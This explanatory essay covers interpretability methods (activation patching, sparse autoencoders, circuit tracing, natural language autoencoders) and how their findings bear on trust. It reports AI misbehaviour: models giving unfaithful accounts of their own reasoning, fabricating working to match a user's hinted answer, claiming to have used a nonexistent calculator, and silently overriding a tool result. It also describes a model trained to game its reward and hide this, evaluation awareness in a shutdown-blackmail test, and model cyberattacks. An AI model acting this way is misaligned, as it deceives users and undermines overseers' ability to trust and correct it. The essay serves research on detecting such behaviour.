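# How popular accounts of interpretability shape trust in model decisions

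## What does it mean to say why a model made a decision?

Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model and how that produces the model's output. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by a training process rather than from rules written by a programmer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms, and their results reach the public, lawmakers and managers as the much shorter claim that we can now see why a model makes its decisions. A "decision" here is any output that someone might act on, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or the next word of a sentence.

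Whether the claim deserves belief depends on what "why" means in it, and that takes some background on how a language model works.

### From text to output

The language models behind chatbots produce text one piece at a time. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose internals anyone can inspect, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on such models. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Part of each revision brings in information from earlier tokens (engineers call this attention), and part of it works on each position separately. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, a step called unembedding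 converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A researcher with access to the model can see all of this. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" is about ten tokens long, so one run produces 10 × 80 × 8,192 numbers, or roughly 6.5 million, without counting the intermediate steps inside each layer. Printing them all would give the researcher a record of how the model arrived at "Rome", but nobody could tell the reason for that answer by reading it.

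In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discussed networks that recognise images and play Go. They had every weight and every elementary operation, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They thought this was because the networks cannot be compressed into a few rules. Noughts and crosses can run in 255,168 ways, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing, so a person can hold the whole strategy in mind. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and any short list leaves out rules that matter a good deal. They expected networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, but allowed that researchers might one day find an intermediate language, between raw numbers and plain English, that compactly describes what a trained network does.

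Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field in which researchers try to identify a model's internal parts and the causal steps between them, is largely a search for such a language. Single neurons work badly as the units of that language because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they link to a concept, such as a city or a refusal. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the causal links between them, that is thought to carry out a task. "The model gets from the landmark to its city through these parts" is a statement about a circuit. It is much shorter than 6.5 million numbers, but it may leave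 out something that matters.

### What a non-expert may be shown

People who use AI systems rarely see circuits. They more often see highlights, which mark the words or image regions that weighed most in an output. For the Colosseum prompt, a good highlight would presumably shade "Colosseum", which is correct but doesn't show what the model did with the word. Chatbots also give written reasons, either on request or as a chain of reasoning before the answer. These read like an explanation, but they are output generated by the same process as the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects experiments in which the written reasoning omitted factors that had affected the model's final answer.

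A finding about a model's internals is different in kind because it comes from people who examined the activations themselves. It also tends to answer a different question. Sharkey and colleagues trace highlight methods to asking why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability to asking how a model solves a general class of problems. Using a finding about a class of problems to explain one decision therefore requires a further argument that the general mechanism was at work in that case and that no other factor decided the outcome.

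In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require explanations in this field to be causal, meaning they describe what produces what, and falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove them wrong. Activation patching is one of the field's basic experiments for testing explanations.

### One patch, four claims

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations. They then run "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". Finally, they rerun the Colosseum prompt and change only the activation at layer 20 on the last token of the landmark's name, replacing it with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. All later layers compute with the replacement,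 and the model answers "Paris".

Even before the transplant, a researcher can look at what the saved activation contains. The logit lens applies the unembedding step early, at a middle layer, to see which tokens the unfinished state is closest to. At layer 20, the Eiffel Tower state is closest to "France", with "Paris" in third place. That supports a *presence claim*, which says that some information can be read from a model's activations. Presence is weak evidence about the reasons for a decision, because later layers may overwrite the information or never use it. For rhyming couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about upcoming words in a model's internal states, but had to swap those states between runs to find out whether the model used it.

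The swap supports a *causal claim*: changing an internal state changes the output in the case tested. Researchers often put a number on the effect. Let *m* be the amount by which the model's score for "Paris" exceeds its score for "Rome". The normalised patch score is then

ρ = (*m* after the patch − *m* for the Colosseum) / (*m* for the Eiffel Tower − *m* for the Colosseum).

If *m* were −4 for the Colosseum, +6 for the Eiffel Tower and +5 after the patch (invented figures), ρ would be 9/10, and patching one activation would have reproduced nine tenths of the difference between the two runs. A ρ near zero means the patch did little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents this score and warns that a successful patch does not prove that the state is the unique cause of the behaviour, nor does a failed one prove that the state is irrelevant.

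One pair of prompts cannot support the conclusion that the model finds the city of any landmark by way of layer 20. That is a *general claim*, a claim that the same mechanism works across a stated range of cases. Lincroft and colleagues note that their patch does not establish that the same site matters for a different pair. It need not matter in a different model either. In the couplet experiments on Google's Gemma-3-27B, the place where an intervention could redirect the rhyme moved to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, interventions worked on the last word and had no effect at the line break. To support a general claim, researchers would have to patch many layers and positions for many landmarks, then check the result on prompts they had not used to find the mechanism.

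A *complete claim* is stronger still, because it means that the account leaves out nothing that mattered to the output. The Eiffel Tower patch cannot support such a claim because both prompts are in English, concern a landmark and ask for a city. The parts of the model that handle those shared features do the same work in both runs, so the patch does not detect them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the parts that distinguish the two, but misses any part that registers "political leader" or "the answer is a country".

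Their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows a further gap. One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If a researcher feeds in random words and restores only the neuron's output, the circuit still predicts "Prize". The copying component looks dispensable on that test, yet disrupting it in a normal run stops the circuit from predicting "Prize". This is because restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient, while disrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Real models are more complicated because a backup component sometimes takes over when researchers disable the usual one.

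Specialists do not always distinguish these claims either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance where a successful patch was described as identifying "the" circuit for a behaviour. The paper attributes this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

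Members of the public who hear "we can see why the model decided" probably take it to mean that the explanation is complete, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Relativized Exhaustivity*, a linguistics paper, starts from the observation that most questions call for an answer that includes everything relevant to the conversation. If someone asks who went to the party and hears two names, they will assume that nobody else of interest was there. By contrast, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, finds that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and instead want to know why one thing happened rather than another. By that standard, the patch gives a rather good answer to the small question of why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris". Neither work tested how people understand statements about AI.

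The two observations are compatible because people can do without most causes but expect to hear about the ones that bear on their purpose. A rejected loan applicant does not care how the model processes English grammar, but she assumes that an account of "why" would include her postcode if it had tipped the decision. Patching some other part of the model does not show whether it did.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

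An explanation can also fail by describing the wrong process. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. The printout of 6.5 million activations is about as faithful as a record can be, but it would convince nobody. A chatbot's remark that the Colosseum stands in the middle of Rome is convincing whatever computation produced it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the case of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no sign that it is wrong.

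An explanation can match a model's answers without being faithful in this sense. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from explanations whose steps match the steps inside the model. A printed table of landmarks and cities could reproduce every answer in the Colosseum experiment and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Researchers cannot directly measure how well the steps match, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

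### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to a model, and reliance is whether the person follows its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people may have to use a system they distrust. A survey showing that an explanation raised trust therefore does not establish whether people will follow the model's next piece of advice.

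What matters for the quality of decisions is whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Two rates capture this:

Overreliance = P(follow | advice wrong)

Underreliance = P(reject | advice right)

The vertical bar means "given that", so overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows. Take an invented record of 100 decisions:

| | Person follows | Person rejects | Total |
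|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Overreliance is 9/20, or 45%, and underreliance is 12/80, or 15%. Separating the rows shows that this person followed nearly half of the model's wrong advice. This is easy to miss in the overall figures, because following 77% of the advice from a model that was right 80% of the time looks like good judgement.

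*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) measured how often medical doctors accepted wrong advice from a simulated AI assistant and rejected correct advice. Each doctor made a diagnosis, saw the assistant's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant. In cases where doctor and assistant first disagreed, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Both errors are harmful, and underreliance is sometimes the larger one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams in a question-answering game, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

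That 1.7% can't be compared with the doctors' 26% because the game study divides by all the questions that people had first got right, while the doctors' figure divides only by disagreements in which the assistant was wrong. Raees and Papangelis list another version, which divides by all initial disagreements. The simple rates also include errors that people would have made without any advice, perhaps five of the nine decisions in the table that followed wrong advice. Most recent experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

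Explanations can move the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose an explanation makes the person in the table more willing to follow the model in general, so that they now accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Underreliance falls from 15% to 5%, and overreliance rises from 45% to 65%. If each case is a yes-or-no choice, the number of correct final decisions rises from 79 to 83 because the model is usually right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would call the explanation a success, although the person now catches only 7 of the model's 20 errors instead of 11.

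## What can current tools show about a model's internals?

If an explanation makes people rely on a model, whether that is good depends partly on whether the explanation is true, and therefore on how researchers arrived at it. The best-known public claims about seeing inside language models are based on three methods from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Sparse autoencoders break an activation into features, circuit tracing follows the influence of features on one another, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a passage of English.

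### Sparse autoencoders

By late 2023, Anthropic researchers had found interpretable features in a small, single-layer model, but it was unclear whether their method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. Their first hypothesis was that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in an activation to varying degrees. Their second was that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by using patterns that barely overlap. If both are true, each activation is a mixture of a few patterns from a very large set, and a second network might be able to recover that set.

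That second network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, one for each feature, and sets any negative strength to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's pattern *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many texts:

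‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes the network to use few of them. Templeton and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 5.

The penalty favours leaving out weak patterns, whether or not they affected the model's answer. In a simple case, an activation contains an amount *a* of a pattern that has length 1 and overlaps with no other active pattern. Giving that pattern's feature the strength *f* adds (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* to the objective, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 5, the autoencoder does best by ignoring any pattern weaker than 2.5 and understating every stronger one by 2.5. Real patterns overlap, so the exact numbers will differ.

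Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on one middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, which is few enough to read through. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations (their spread around the average), leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

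Training produces features without names, so researchers name each one after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For one feature these passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge, and for another they were about brain science. Templeton and colleagues then asked a different model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well each label fitted the text at many points where the feature was active. When they changed the strength of features while Claude 3 Sonnet was running, its output changed in ways that matched the labels. They picked their first examples because the meanings were clear, and did not present them as typical of all the features.

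The labelled passages support a presence claim, and the interventions support a causal claim for the prompts tested. Neither explains why the model gave a particular answer in ordinary use. Turning a feature up shows how it can change the output, but the feature may have had a different effect when nobody interfered. The paper's abstract describes the set of features as incomplete and reports that the researchers had no rigorous way to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The researchers also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned readers not to read too much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without telling lies.

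Researchers now dispute whether they need this second network. Its proponents argued that single neurons were too hard to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and Cammarata takes a similar view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features at one layer does not show how the model gets from that layer to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes their method in detail.

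The researchers first built a replacement model, which uses a network of 30 million features instead of the parts of the original that work on each position separately. They had trained this network to approximate what those parts compute. They did not replace attention, but copied the original model's attention patterns for each prompt and treated them as fixed. They also added "error nodes", which hold the difference between the replacement and the original on that prompt. These nodes make the replacement's output match the original's, but nobody can interpret them.

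They used this to draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the connections show the influence of one feature on another. Because the full graph is very large, they removed the parts that contributed little to the output, grouped the remaining features by hand and labeled each group. The graph describes the replacement model, so at this stage it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they changed the same features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

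Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole association, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

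This is good evidence that an internal state representing Texas affects the answer to this prompt. It is better evidence than the suppression results for the intermediate features. The intervention technique holds activations in the earlier layers at set values, so some of those results had to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route, so "the model works out the state first" is a true but incomplete description of how the model answers even this nine-word prompt.

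#### When the stated method differs from the traced one

The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They also traced the "95" in that longer conversation and found the same features active as before.

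Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains its addition to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed. Its account of carrying the 1 would satisfy most readers, and its answer is correct, so nothing in the conversation would lead anyone to doubt the explanation.

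The last-digit feature also appeared outside arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Results like these support the general but narrow claim that the same feature helps with addition in several quite different kinds of text.

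In a more troubling case, the researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written working gave an intermediate value of 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. According to the graph, the model had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" and "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the working consistently ended at those instead. A user who suggested an answer and then checked the written steps would have seen a calculation that appeared to confirm it.

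Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about concluding that a computation is absent because a graph doesn't show it. When they gave the model no hint, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. They concluded that the model was probably guessing, but could not rule out a computation that their method misses. The same caution applies to the addition example, where the evidence that the model uses the rough estimate and the last digit is stronger than the evidence that it never carries the 1.

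#### A medical example and the success rate

One of the case studies resembles a decision that people might act on. Researchers told the model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly elevated liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't name, and features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders as an alternative diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder.

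From the graph, a doctor could learn which diagnosis lay behind the model's question and that pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to it. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and they warn against concluding that the tools justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. A second example, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, shows why. The model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph did not settle whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses, and the features for an acute heart condition received only weak input from the symptoms listed.

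The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

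Some of the gaps come from the method's design. Because it takes attention patterns as given, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another, such as why it used the hint about the cosine. The graph also leaves out features that should have been active but were not, which matters when researchers want to know why a model failed to refuse a dangerous request. Other gaps appeared in the tests. The researchers had traced how the model declines questions about people it does not recognise, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. They took this, and the unusually strong interventions they needed, as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism.

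The work therefore supports causal claims about individual prompts and a few general claims, such as the one about addition, but not a complete account of any decision. The researchers think it very likely that a safety audit using the method would miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. The method may also fail to explain the particular decision a customer asks about, since it works for only a quarter of prompts.

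### Natural language autoencoders

Both methods leave much interpretation to specialists. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

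If *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) the description and *R* the reconstructor, training tries to reduce the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to a small error. The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

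#### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that under this objective a description only has to help the reconstructor. It doesn't have to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In one of their examples, the verbaliser's description for a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The name still correctly indicates that the subject is Korean, historical and about a dynasty, so it probably brings the reconstruction closer to the right activation, and training can reward false claims of this sort. The researchers also found that deleting individual false claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more when the claims were related to the subject.

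A good reconstruction can also show only that the description identifies the right activation, as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of a similar system in which the descriptions picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The system's developer took this as evidence that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it.

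The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, because they train together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently came to depend on false wording in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own system by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is in the meaning of the sentences rather than the exact words. These results make a hidden code seem less likely, but they give less assurance that the descriptions are true, because a false description would still be false after paraphrasing or translation.

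The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because of how the verbaliser was trained. Copies of the model without preparation produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on examples that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote from the text alone. They asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text stopped, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser kept the style of these examples, short paragraphs with bold headings, through later training. Fluency is therefore no evidence that a description is faithful.

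#### What the evaluations found

The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they expected an activation to contain certain information. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers used these tests to compare versions of the method, not to show that it beats the alternatives, because a model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

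The descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. Users of such a tool most want to know what the model was inferring or intending, but there is no original to check those claims against, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for them.

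Researchers can test whether a description of a model's activation captures something that affects its output by editing the description and intervening on the activation. In one experiment, they used the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, which turns descriptions into activations, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent. Replacing the activation outright with one built from the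 edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The experiment supports a causal claim about the planned rhyme, but the effect is weaker and less reliable than the description's wording might lead a reader to expect.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt contained an obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by searching the training data and finding such examples.

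In the second case, the researchers had the model solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a program they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that features for a number ending in 91 outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also contained references to deception, which could easily have become the headline. Because these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

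The most consequential finding concerned evaluation awareness, a model's representation of its situation as a test. If models behave better when they detect a test, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined. In the example the researchers present, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

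To measure this more widely, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They applied the measure to 16 sets of tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of them, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

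Nobody can observe how the model interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences could have been due to chance. These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention.

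The percentages themselves mean much less. If a single description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of responses in which the model did not suspect a test. The low figure for coding sessions suggests that the real error rate is far lower, but the example shows how much the result depends on the number of tokens sampled. The measure can also miss cases, and on the blackmail test it flagged fewer responses than the written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

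They also ran a trial with a known answer. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated this model with a natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. Success depended on which layer the natural language autoencoder read. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the cause, while those of a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual symptoms. A description that does not mention a hidden aim is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

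A natural language autoencoder on its own supports only tentative presence claims, because individual details are often wrong. Edits like those used for the rhyme can add a causal claim. The method cannot support a complete claim, because it describes the state at one point and not the computation that led there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it cannot show which algorithm a model uses, or which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A sparse autoencoder connects each feature to the activation by a simple calculation that anyone with access can check, whereas the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser is itself a large language model and might infer things that were never in the activation.

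### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes that goal as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into components and explaining how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

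One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and such investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted. The faulty training examples in the Opus 4.6 audit showed that an incomplete answer can be very useful in this work, provided that investigators can check it by other means.

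## How often are findings about internals wrong, partial or not unique?

Investigators need to check interpretability findings by other means because a method can return a convincing result where there is nothing to find. Researchers have tested for this by applying the methods to networks that have learned nothing. They have also searched for rival explanations of the same behaviour and compared the methods with simpler ones. These studies measure different things on different models, so they don't give an error rate for the field, but they bear on whether a feature or circuit can support a claim about a model's decision.

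### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. That analysis compared many places without correcting for the number of comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance.

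*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. The paper uses "dead salmon" for an analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, with random numbers in place of the learned weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the untrained copy's activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove correlations like these, but it would not help with a method that gives strong results for any network, trained or not.

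In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a Llama model wrote a description based on passages that activated the feature, then tried to use it to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. In the larger models, scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks. They fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it occurred.

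The control suggests that the good scores came from the input words. A random network scrambles its input, but a given word starts from the same code each time, so an autoencoder can still find a pattern for it. The examples from random networks include features that respond to "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". These features are easy to describe but reflect nothing the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between autoencoder features in trained and random models. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and the spread grew from layer to layer only in the trained models. This suggests that trained models do develop more abstract features, and that the usual score misses the difference. A well-described feature is therefore evidence of what sort of text activates it, but separate evidence is needed to show that the model learned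 the concept or uses it in a decision.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. One version fixed the features' patterns at random values, another fixed at random how the features respond to activations, and a third let the patterns move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing features produces precise changes in the model's behaviour.

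The editing result is more serious, because a successful intervention is the usual evidence for a causal claim. Changing the activation did change the output, so the causal claim still holds. But if partly random features allow equally good edits, a good edit does not show that a feature is one of the units the model computes with.

The third version is only partly random, however. Its patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At that limit, a pattern of length 1 has the form 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training can therefore determine 0.6², or 36%, of the pattern's squared length, so real learning may partly explain the good scores.

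### Testing a finding against random networks

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat a finding as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds in randomised networks. Researchers first choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. They then repeat the analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

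*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

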